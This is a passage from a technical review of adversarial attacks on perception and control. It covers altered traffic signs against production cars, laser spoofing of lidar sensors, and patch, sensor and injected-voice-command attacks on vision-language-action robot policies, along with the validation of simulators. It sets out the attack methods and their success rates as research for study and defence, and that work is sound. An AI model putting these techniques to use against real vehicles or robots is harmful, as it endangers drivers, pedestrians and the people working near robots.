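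A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear to misread the sign, though McAfee calls this test "very limited". The attack had been found on the older camera, and a different alteration might still work on the newer one. Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. Even a driver who misread it, though, would probably realise that 85 mph made no sense on that road.

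### Three attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large comparison between car models. They looked for hiding attacks that had worked in printed form on detectors they were not designed for, and found three: the 2018 stickers, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They made 12 altered signs, using each attack with two source models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

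The tests used four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four were tested. Car 1 reads only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limit signs, and Car 2 reads both. Each of these five sign-reading functions was tested against six attack versions, giving 30 combinations with three runs each.

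The cars don't show the driver what the detector finds in each frame, so the researchers watched the display. A stop sign should appear before the car passes it. A speed limit appears only as the car passes the sign, because that is where the new limit begins. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when it should have. All the cars showed the unaltered signs in every run. The table shows how often each attack hid a sign:

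| Attack | Published transfer rate | Made with YOLO v5 | Made with Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 18.9% | 0 of 15 runs | 3 of 15 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |

All six successes came from Car 2's stop-sign function. The same car read the speed-limit sign correctly in all 18 attacked runs.

The overall rate of 6.67% exaggerates the gap between this test and the published results. The 2018 stickers and SIB were originally attacks on stop signs, but three of the five functions in this test read speed limits. On the two stop-sign functions, each of these two attacks worked in 3 of 12 runs, or 25%. That is slightly above the published rate for the 2018 stickers and roughly half the published rate for SIB, but it is a very rough figure because it reflects one successful combination out of four. FTE's result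 still differs most clearly from its published rate.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because they count the market share of all five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assume that one model represents everything a brand sells.

### Signs that stay in memory

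During the tests, the researchers noticed that Car 2 kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign. To find out how long this memory lasted, they parked each car, showed it a roadside sign ahead for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot where the sign had been.

In all three runs of every version of the test, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the removed sign were still there. Even after seeing the sign for only one second and waiting a minute, Car 2 displayed the stop sign until it passed the spot where the sign had been, and all three cars displayed the speed limit after passing that spot. An ordinary tracker usually drops a lost object within three seconds, but these cars stored both the sign's type and its position. Car 1 did not retain the stop sign in any run.

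The table shows how much this memory weakens each hiding attack, according to the formula described earlier. The researchers filmed each printed attack outdoors with the detector it was originally designed for:

| Attack | Average share of frames in which it hid the sign | Share in its weakest 5 m band | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
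| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 m and in 74.5% beyond 25 m. But it almost never worked between 15 and 20 m, where a car would have plenty of time to detect and store the sign.

Appearing attacks benefit from the same memory, even on unfamiliar detectors. On six such detectors, SIB's appearing attack has an estimated success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test any appearing attacks on the cars, so these rates are still only calculations.

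The same asymmetry affects defences. A filter that stops half of all attacks on individual frames could be very useful against hiding attacks, where it can succeed by restoring a single detection, but nearly useless against appearing attacks, where it has to block every false detection.

### Why did most of the attacks fail?

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory was a major reason, partly because the formula's average of about 13% on unfamiliar detectors is fairly close to the 6.67% on the cars.

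The results for Cars 1 and 2 suggest that lasting memory was not the main protection. Car 1 had no lasting memory, yet it resisted all six versions of the stop-sign attack. Car 2 had lasting memory and was the only car that any attack fooled. Memory may still have protected Cars 3 and 4, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the detectors' output for each frame.

Car 1 might also have a shorter memory. The shortest wait in the experiment was 20 seconds, long enough for a car to travel about 45 m at the test speed of 5 mph. The experiment would not have detected a memory of 10 or 15 seconds, but such a memory could have helped Car 1 in the attack tests.

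The agreement between 13% and 6.67% is also weak evidence, because the formula's estimate assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph. A car covers the last 30 m in about 2.2 seconds at 30 mph and about 13 seconds at 5 mph, so the slower car has six times as long to detect the sign once. The formula would have predicted a lower success rate at the speed of the actual tests.

Differences between detectors are a simpler explanation. Attacks often fail on detectors they were not designed for, even when no memory is involved. FTE's 35.7% on six public detectors is an example. The results for Car 2 also suggest that transfer is hard to predict. The 2018 stickers worked on it only when made with Faster R-CNN, and SIB worked only when made with YOLO v5, so neither model was a reliable substitute for the car's own detector.

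Car 2's failures are in some ways harder to explain than the other cars' successes. It could store a sign after seeing it for one second, so its detector must have missed the altered stop sign for nearly the whole approach. The 2018 stickers fell far short of this, even against the detector they were designed for. Wang, Xie and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or that long development cycles had left the car with an older design, but they have no evidence from inside the car for either explanation.

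Errors in rebuilding the attacks could also have lowered the success rates. The team checked for this by repeating the original tests with the same source models and distances. The rebuilt 2018 stickers succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with a published rate of 63.5%. FTE reached 98.7% (published: 98.8%), and SIB reached 84.5% (published: 60.5%). These results make it unlikely that the rebuilt attacks were generally weak. But they were measured on the detectors the attacks were designed for, and two patterns that do equally well there could still differ in how well they transfer to other detectors.

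The original FTE paper reported success against a commercial car of an unnamed model, with one attempt per test. The two studies are compatible if that car's detector was more like the source model. The rebuilt pattern may also have lacked whatever made the original pattern transfer.

Map data can't explain the failures. Some cars could in principle look up a speed limit instead of reading it from a sign, but no map would have included signs that the researchers had put up for an afternoon.

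### How close was the test to ordinary driving?

The researchers tested the cars on the roof of a car park with no other vehicles or pedestrians present, between 1 and 4 pm on sunny days. They measured the light to keep it within a narrow range, started each run about 50 m from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. These controls kept people safe and made the runs comparable, but they excluded most of what varies on a road.

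The low speed probably made hiding attacks look less dangerous than they would be in traffic. An attack that hides the sign in most frames may fail when the car's camera has 13 seconds to capture one good view, but succeed when it has only two seconds. A slow approach would make appearing attacks look more dangerous, since it gives them more chances to cause one false detection. The effect of bright sunshine is harder to predict, because poor light can make both the attack pattern and the sign harder to see.

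The test also recorded only whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it would have driven through a junction. Even Car 2's 100% is therefore a rate of missing warnings, not of dangerous driving. A missing warning matters most if the driver relies on the display or if the car brakes for signs by itself. The closed-loop tests described earlier did measure driving, but they used open-source software in a simulated car. Neither kind of test shows how a production car would drive when its sign reader fails.

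### A later attack that makes signs appear

If sign memory helps appearing attacks, they should do well on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested one such attack, DiffSign, on two cars from leading brands. DiffSign uses a text-to-image model to produce images that look like logos or street art to people but that a detector classifies as a chosen traffic sign. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent check.

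The researchers drove each car past the printed pattern ten times per set-up, with the pattern either in front of the car or off to the side. They tested one car with a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other with a false "Children Crossing" sign. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that a sign stored during one run could not count as a success in the next. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of all runs.

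The cars' result for the speed-limit pattern is close to the result from filming, where YOLO v5, the source model, detected the false sign in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day. A drop would not have been surprising, because the researchers did not know the cars' detectors.

If a picture of a sign would also fool people, a car that reads it as real has not made much of a mistake. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. However, fewer than half (41%) thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find it odd.

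The 97% result fits the prediction that memory makes appearing attacks easier, but doesn't prove it. Ma and colleagues tested different cars with a new attack, DiffSign, which was much better than earlier attacks at fooling unfamiliar detectors. In a digital comparison on stop signs, the earlier SIB appearing attack succeeded in 98.6% of images against its source model but in no more than 20.4% against any of seven other detectors. DiffSign averaged 82.7% across all eight. To separate the effect of memory from the strength of the attack, researchers would need to test hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength on the same cars.

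The new attack was also weaker at night, when the false stop sign worked in 47.8% of filmed frames, compared with 85.4% on a sunny day. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with memory would still display the sign every time at night. Their claim follows from the memory rule, but they tested the cars only on a sunny afternoon.

Displaying a false sign is also easier than making a car stop for one. In a simulator, a car stopped for the DiffSign pattern in all ten runs and for SIB's pattern in none. The simulated car recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect its driving. The memory formula counts a detection at any distance as a success, so its estimate of 64.2% for SIB's appearing attack may overstate the danger of unnecessary braking.

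### Older and newer lidar sensors

An attacker can shine a laser at a lidar sensor to disturb its distance measurements, which can make a false object appear or a real one disappear. Nearly all earlier studies of this attack had used the same sensor, the VLP-16 from 2016. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared generations of hardware more fully by testing nine commercial sensors, three from the first generation and six newer ones.

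Many of the earlier results did not extend beyond the VLP-16. It was the only sensor on which the researchers could create a false object with a precisely chosen shape, which earlier work on false objects had assumed was possible. Most of the newer sensors randomly vary the timing of their laser pulses, and one marks its pulses with a code. Manufacturers added these features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also defeated the best existing method of removing objects.

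A different removal attack, which does not depend on the sensor's timing, still worked on most of the newer sensors. The researchers measured it on five of them, and three lost thousands of distance points. The sensor with coded pulses lost only 113. The fifth lost 28, but mainly because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength, and another team with the right laser might well have succeeded.

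The benefit of a newer sensor also depended on the software that used its data. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues calculated how often a false car would fool one type of detector if the sensor varied its timing as the newer models do. The attack's average success rate was 10% against a version trained on data from Baidu's Apollo project and 100% against a version of the same design trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A carmaker could therefore install the newer sensor and gain almost no protection against false objects.

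LiDAR sensors with coded pulses had seemed safe only because nobody had yet designed an attack for them, as was also true of the printed stop signs of 2017. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested two such sensors in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The earlier attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, but a new one removed 96% from one sensor and 100% from the other.

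The researchers then tested the attacks on a private road against a car with a lidar on its roof, driving at up to 60 km/h. With a newer sensor that varies its timing, the detector under attack missed a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance at 60 km/h (excluding the driver's reaction time). Driving faster did not weaken the attack. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time at distances beyond 10 m, so the attack caused most but not all of the misses. Against a sensor with coded pulses, the new attack succeeded every time at 60 km/h until the car was 40 m away, but its success rate fell to 50% by 20 m.

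Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by open-source driving software, and it crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. The vehicle had a first-generation sensor and drove at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed road, so the test was further from ordinary use than the crash suggests. The tests at 60 km/h used newer sensors, but they measured only whether the detector missed the pedestrian, not whether an automated vehicle would have braked. No single test combined a newer sensor, normal speed and automated driving.

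Unlike the four-car study, this work tested commercial sensors on research vehicles, without a carmaker's own software. A production vehicle might compare its lidar data with camera and radar data and detect mismatches. Better lidar processing may also help. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still describes the protections in modern sensors as insufficient, and tries to reconstruct the missing scene from the sensor's raw signal.

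## Attacks and disturbances against robots run by vision-language-action models

A carmaker's software can keep a detector's errors from affecting the rest of the car, for example by remembering signs it has already detected. A VLA controls the robot's movements directly, so its main protection against errors is the chance to correct them using the next camera image.

### How an error grows or fades

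OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024 and the usual target in this research, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. For each shift or rotation, the model picks one of 256 values. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that neighbouring values are so close that moving the model's choice from one to the next has almost no effect. They therefore designed patches to make the movements as wrong as possible. Whether a wrong movement ruins the task depends on how the model responds to the result.

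Suppose that a patch pushes the gripper $d$ millimetres off course at every step, and that the policy's response to each new image leaves a fraction $a$ of the existing error in place. The error then follows

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+d$$

In an invented example, a patch adds an error of $d=2$ mm to each of 30 movements. If the policy removes a fifth of the existing error at each step ($a=0.8$), the error levels off at 10 mm. If it ignores the error ($a=1$), the error reaches 60 mm. If it increases the error by a tenth at each step ($a=1.1$), the error reaches 330 mm. A gripper that can be 15 mm off and still grasp a cup succeeds only in the first case, although the patch adds the same error to each movement in all three.

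An attack can also raise $a$. A patch that stays in view may do this by keeping the policy from detecting how far off the arm is. An attack that alters only a few images does less harm if $a$ is below 1, because the error fades once the images return to normal. But later movements can't correct some errors, such as dropping a glass.

Small errors can be enough to ruin a task. In simulation, several patches from Wang, Liu and colleagues changed the targeted movements by an average of only 11% to 18% of the largest possible error, and OpenVLA failed every run. Attacks can also be more effective when they focus on certain moments. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the surface patterns of the objects that the robot handles. OpenVLA failed 82.1% of simulated runs when the pattern was designed to work equally well throughout the task, and 88.1% when the design concentrated on the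 moments when the scene changes fastest, such as the grasp.

Evidence also suggests that a policy can correct itself during an attack. *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark without real robots, adds misleading words to the camera images. When OpenVLA completed its task despite the words, it took about 21 more steps on average than without them, probably because it hesitated or went off course and then recovered.

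Some errors don't matter because the task doesn't require the affected movement. The supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes a patch that stopped the gripper from rotating about one axis. The robot still picked up the bowl because it didn't need that rotation. Across all the simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed in 73.4% of runs with this kind of patch, 97.8% with one that stopped the gripper from moving in one direction, and 23.5% with no patch.

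### Simulated and real results side by side

Four studies attacked VLAs both in the LIBERO simulator and on real robot arms. LIBERO has four groups of tasks. The Spatial group varies the positions of the objects, the Object group varies the objects, the Goal group varies the goal, and the Long group has tasks with several stages.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used a colourful patch covering 5% of the camera image. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used OpenVLA to design a patch intended to transfer to other policies. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, interfered with the robot's cameras and microphone. Chen, Huang and colleagues used altered objects.

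The policies include OpenVLA-OFT, which is OpenVLA with a better training method, and π0 and π0-fast, which are from a separate family by the company Physical Intelligence. A trial is one rollout, and it fails if the robot doesn't complete the task. The figures for *Phantom Menace* cover only its six camera attacks, at the strongest simulated setting.

| Study | Simulated failures under attack | Real failures under attack | Real trials | Policy on the real robot | Form of the real attack |
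|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Up to 100% | 43% | 100 | OpenVLA | Patch placed in the scene |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | 94% for one version of OpenVLA-OFT, 14% for π0 | All | Three tasks, three times each | Not named | Patch placed in the scene |
| Lu, Chen and colleagues | 25% to 84%, depending on the policy | 95% | 240 | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast | Light, electromagnetic signals or ultrasound aimed at the camera |
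| Chen, Huang and colleagues | 69% to 88%, depending on the policy | 67% | 100 per task | Not named in the main text | 3D-printed objects with altered surfaces |

No row gives both simulated and real results for the same policy, task and attack. The real robots did simple tabletop jobs, such as putting a carrot on a plate, rather than the LIBERO tasks. *Phantom Menace* comes closest, because it tested the same four models and the same kinds of attack in both settings, but it retrained the models for its real robot.

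Two of the papers also have results labelled "physical" that come from the simulator. Wang, Liu and colleagues designed some patches using images from real robots, then tested them in LIBERO, as did Lu, Yu and colleagues. Those results show how well a patch transfers from real images to simulated ones, not how well it works on a real robot.

### Did the real world halve the attack?

Wang, Liu and colleagues compare the 43% on the real arm with 85.9% in simulation, but most of the apparent drop in the attack's strength may come from the choice of comparison. The 85.9% is for the Spatial tasks, where this patch caused the most failures. OpenVLA failed 32.1%, 49.5% and 60.5% of runs in the other three groups, so the average over all four was 57.0%.

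The two figures also measure different things. The simulated one includes runs that OpenVLA would have failed anyway, while the robot test, according to the supplement, used only tasks that the policy could do without the patch. Across the four simulated groups, the patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 43.0%, a relative drop of 44%, which is almost the same as the 43% on the real arm.

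The close match is partly luck, because the tasks, robot and camera were all different. The policy may also fail occasionally even without the patch, so the patch may not have caused all of the real failures. But these results are poor evidence that the physical world weakened the attack.

A later test shows that a printed patch can do much more damage. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, published in June 2026, tested OpenVLA on a different arm, running each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. These are relative drops of 83% and 86%, about twice the drop in the earlier robot test.

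In this test's control trials, which had no patch, OpenVLA failed 28% and 42% of the time. The 67% in *Tex3D* is harder to interpret, because the main text gives no failure rate for the real robot with ordinary objects. Lu, Yu and colleagues' nine failures in nine runs would imply a true failure rate of at least 72% if the runs were independent, but they also don't report how often the robot failed without the patch.

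Lu, Yu and colleagues suggest that real robots partly compensate for bad decisions by smoothing their movements. They use this plausible idea to explain why their "physical" patches did less damage, but those results came from the simulator. A more likely cause is that the patches were designed on images of real scenes and then tested on simulated ones. In the runs on a real robot, smoothing didn't keep any of the tasks from failing.

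### The effect of a fixed viewpoint

*Tex3D* gives a better explanation of why simulation can overstate the danger from a patch. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared their altered objects with a flat patch made with Wang, Liu and colleagues' method. In simulation, with the usual camera and objects, the flat patch caused failures in 100% of runs. The failure rate fell to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the objects. On the real robot, it ranged from 40.8% to 50.8%, depending on the patch's position.

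More than half of the drop in the patch's effectiveness appeared within the simulator, once the viewpoint differed from the one the patch was designed for. The altered objects lost much less of their effect, causing failures in 80.8% to 88.1% of runs under the simulated changes and about 67% on the real robot. A pattern that covers an object stays visible as the object turns, while a flat patch can look squashed when seen at an angle.

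With a fixed viewpoint, the simulator also ranked the attacks incorrectly. It rated the flat patch as more dangerous than the altered objects, at 100% against 88.1%, but the altered objects did more damage in the real tests. Varying the viewpoint in the simulator corrected the ranking, so a tester could have found the error without a robot.

### Sensor attacks that were worse in reality

*Phantom Menace* found a difference in the opposite direction. Lu, Chen and colleagues reproduced the effects of each sensor attack in software, based on their own recordings or earlier research. They chose the settings in the simulator, then attacked a real Franka arm that had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere. The six camera attacks blinded the camera with a laser, projected an image, added coloured stripes in two ways, cut out part of the picture or blurred it.

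The table shows the failure rates. The figures from simulation are averages over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, and those for camera attacks use the strongest version of each attack.

| Policy | Simulated, no attack | Simulated, camera attacks | Real, no attack | Real, camera attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 84.4% | 5 of 10 | 60 of 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.9% | 28.2% | 2 of 10 | 59 of 60 |
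| π0 | 5.9% | 24.9% | 0 of 10 | 49 of 60 |
| π0-fast | 14.5% | 24.8% | 0 of 10 | 60 of 60 |

In tests by Lu, Chen and colleagues, simulation greatly understated the danger of attacks for three of the four policies. These three usually completed their tasks under attack in simulation but hardly ever did on the real arm. The paper describes the simulated and real conclusions as strongly aligned, which is fair for the fourth policy, OpenVLA. The gap is clearest for projected images. At the strongest setting, π0 failed between 2% and 23% of simulated runs, depending on the group of tasks, but 9 of 10 real ones. Ten trials are few, but nine failures still imply a true failure rate of at least 61%.

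The policies may have been more fragile on the real robot, where they had learned the task from only one hour of demonstrations. Lu, Chen and colleagues suspect that in LIBERO, π0 and π0-fast had memorised which actions go with which scene, so they could finish a task without clear images. The real equipment may also have disturbed the images more than the software did. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the task, the training and the attack all changed together.

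Simulation predicted the physical results better for false voice commands. In this attack, an inaudible signal told the robot to ignore its instruction and not move. OpenVLA-OFT obeyed the false command nearly every time in simulation and failed its task in all ten real runs. π0 and π0-fast often ignored the command in simulation, and each completed the task in nine of ten real runs. Speech recognition turns the sound into text before the VLA receives it, so the simulated and real commands probably reached the model in much the same form. No such step removes the differences between simulated and real lasers or blurred lenses.

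The mismatch also matters when testing defences. Lu, Chen and colleagues retrained the policies on a mixture of normal and attacked images, and the gains in simulation were sometimes large. Under moderate blur, for example, OpenVLA's success rate on the Object tasks rose from 0% to 66.6%. If the real attacks are harsher than the simulated ones, these results overstate how well retraining would protect a real robot.

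### Misleading words and impossible instructions

*VLA-RISK* covers 3,784 episodes of robot tasks and driving. It tests misleading words in the image and instructions that the robot can't follow, such as fetching a "red blue cup" or moving a drawer upward. It concludes that the instructions do more damage, reporting an average attack success rate of 64.0% for them and 38.9% for the misleading words.

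For the robot tasks, these average attack success rates measure nearly opposite things. For misleading words, the rate is the share of the policy's successes that the attack removed. For impossible instructions, it is the share that remained, because the benchmark treats carrying out such an instruction as a failure of judgement. A wrong label on an object cut OpenVLA's task success rate from 72.5% to 31.0%, which is an attack success rate of 57%. Contradictory descriptions of the object cut its task success rate only to 55.0%, but this counts as an attack success rate of 76%.

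In these simple tasks, misleading words lowered OpenVLA's success rate much more than impossible instructions did. Impossible instructions had the larger effect when OpenVLA had to choose a painting from a description. They lowered its success rate from 78.1% to between 25.0% and 43.8%, while misleading words lowered it to between 62.5% and 65.6%. Averaged over all the robot results, each kind of attack lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points.

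Carrying out an impossible instruction may or may not be dangerous. A robot asked for a "red blue cup" may do what the person wanted by fetching the only cup on the table. A robot that tries to pour a bottle upward could make a mess.

In the driving part of *VLA-RISK*, the model predicted a path from recorded street images, so its choices couldn't change the images that followed. Without this feedback, the test can't show whether an error of half a metre in the predicted path would disappear at the next correction or put the car in the wrong lane.

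### Disturbances without an attacker

Robots also have to cope with fallen objects, changes in the light and unfamiliar things on the table. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) varied the rotation of objects, the position and strength of a lamp, and the position on the table of ordinary pictures, such as barcodes, that were not designed to fool the policy. A search program tried different settings in LIBERO and moved towards those that made the policy fail.

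On the Long tasks, OpenVLA failed 98% of runs with the worst rotations, 89% with the worst lighting and 90% with the worst picture positions. The average of 92% is the basis for the paper's claim of over 90% failure. With random settings, it failed 77%, 60% and 52% of runs, or 63% on average. With no disturbance, it still failed 46.3%, about half of the 92% figure.

The failure rate in a worst case found by search can be much higher than the failure rate in use, because the search looks for rare failures on purpose. Suppose 1% of possible settings make a robot fail and all settings are equally common. The robot will fail 1% of the time in use. The search in *Eva-VLA* tries ten settings in each of 50 rounds, and even 500 random tries would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. A tester who then repeats a setting that failed could report a failure rate near 100%.

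The worst settings seem to be unusual. π0.5, a 2025 successor to π0, failed 98% of the Spatial tasks with the rotations the search found. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues spread the settings ten times more widely around the same centre, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations.

Random settings don't give the failure rate in use either, because they make an upside-down bowl as likely as an upright one. To estimate that rate, a tester would need to weight each condition by how often it occurs. Some rotations may also make the task itself harder for any policy. A bottle on its side may need a different grasp from an upright one, so these failures may not all be errors of perception.

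The search is still useful for finding weaknesses to fix. Liu, Ruan and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the bad settings, which reduced its worst-case failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotated objects and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures. The model's failure rate without disturbances rose only from 4% to 5%. They also showed a real arm failing under all three kinds of disturbance, but the main text gives only examples, with no failure rates to compare with the simulated ones.

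### Do the results hold for newer policies?

Newer policies fail less often without an attack, but their resistance to disturbances has improved unevenly. The table compares the average simulated failure rates of OpenVLA and π0.5:

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, *Eva-VLA* | 23.5% | 4.0% |
| Worst lighting | 63.0% | 12.0% |
| Worst picture positions | 71.0% | 46.0% |
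| Worst object rotations | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Altered object surfaces, *Tex3D* | 88.1% | 69.3% |

A developer could reasonably conclude that π0.5 handles changes in lighting much better than OpenVLA, but not that it handles rotated objects better. Lighting was a serious problem for OpenVLA and a minor one for π0.5, so OpenVLA's results are a poor guide to a newer policy, even for ranking its weaknesses.

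A newer policy can look safer than it is when tested with attacks designed on an older one. Patches that Lu, Yu and colleagues designed on OpenVLA lowered π0's success rate only from 92.0% to 86.0%, or to 83.5% when the patches were made from real-robot images. Surface patterns that Chen, Huang and colleagues designed on OpenVLA made π0.5 fail in about 32% of runs, but patterns designed on π0.5 itself made it fail in 69.3%. π0.5 had different weaknesses, which an attacker with access to the model could still find.

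None of the policies named in these results dates from 2026. Even the printed-patch test from June 2026 used OpenVLA, which was then two years old. The later policies that Lu, Chen and colleagues tested on a real arm were also vulnerable, so there is no reason to assume newer training has solved the problem. Anyone testing how a 2026 policy behaves under attack will have to design attacks for that policy, because patches made for OpenVLA would probably understate the danger.

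## How well simulators predict the performance of real robots

Real rollouts are slow because someone has to watch the robot and put the objects back after each attempt. Most tests of VLAs, including most of the attacks just described, are therefore run in simulation. The studies that tried attacks in both settings didn't match the conditions closely enough to check the simulators, so tests without an attacker are better evidence of simulator accuracy. Several groups have run the same policies on matching real and simulated tasks and measured how closely the results agree.

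### Three measures of agreement

Suppose that a tester runs $N$ policies, and that policy $i$ succeeds in a share $R_i$ of its real rollouts and $S_i$ of its simulated ones. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages over all policies. The result is 1 if the real and simulated rates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

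The Spearman rank correlation, $\rho$, compares only the order. It replaces each success rate with its rank and applies the same formula. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator misranks against it and takes the largest difference in real-world success rate between the policy and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences, so it is 0 if the simulator orders every pair correctly.

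These measures can disagree. In an invented example, four policies succeed in 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of real rollouts and in 20%, 10%, 90% and 80% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, because the gap between the weak pair and the strong pair dominates it, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.6 and the MMRV is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A developer who used the simulated results to choose between the two strong policies would pick the worse one. A high Pearson correlation may therefore mean only that the simulator separates bad policies from good ones.

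All three measures are also unaffected by errors that shift every policy's success rate by the same amount. If three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of real rollouts and in 50%, 70% and 90% of simulated ones, both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. But the best policy fails in 30% of real rollouts, three times as often as in simulation.

### Collecting real trials from many laboratories

The validation of a simulator is only as good as the real results it is compared with, and a single laboratory can test robots in only a few scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread real-world testing over seven universities. All use DROID, a standard set-up with a Franka arm on a movable table, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot.

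An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one, and explains the choice. The next comparison can use a different scene and task.

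To turn these choices into a ranking, a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A policy whose ability is one unit higher than its opponent's should win 73% of the time. The program finds the abilities that best fit all the recorded choices. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, because a comparison gives little information when the task is trivial or impossible for both policies.

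RoboArena's evaluators collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in all, and ranked all seven by average progress score. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference ranking better than did the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. However, the comparison favours RoboArena because the reference used the same tasks and included the same rollouts, while the conventional test used other tasks and did not cover the reference's scenes.

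Researchers now usually check simulators against RoboArena, but its evaluators choose their own tasks, so its scores are not success rates for any particular job. An attack test also has to change only one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that the free choice of scenes makes this hard.

### Simulators that copy real scenes

Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that copy common real robot set-ups, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2025). They concentrated on differences between simulation and reality in how the arm responds to commands and how the scene looks. In more than 1,500 paired evaluations, with two types of robot and eight families of tasks, simulated performance correlated strongly with real performance. SIMPLER also reflected how sensitive individual policies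 were to changed conditions.

SIMPLER takes its backgrounds from photographs, which works only if the camera stays still. Most newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead reconstructs the whole scene in 3D. Someone films the scene for two to five minutes, and software represents it as many small coloured discs, which it can draw from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces for a physics engine, and a generative model turns photographs of the objects into 3D models. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

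These scenes look realistic to people, but at first, tests in them did not produce reliable rankings of policies. To find out why, Jain and colleagues mixed real and simulated parts in the same rollout. Performance did not drop when a policy saw real images but the arm moved as it would in simulation. It fell by about 25% across three tasks when the policy saw simulated images and the arm moved normally. So the images were the main problem, as they were for the model car in the driving tests. The team solved it by briefly retraining each policy on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, to get it used to the simulator's graphics.

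The 2026 conference version of *PolaRiS* compares five policies in six scenes, with 20 real rollouts per policy in each scene, or 600 in total. The main comparison used only 1,500 of the project's more than 93,000 simulated rollouts. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.83, compared with 0.9 in the 2025 preprint.

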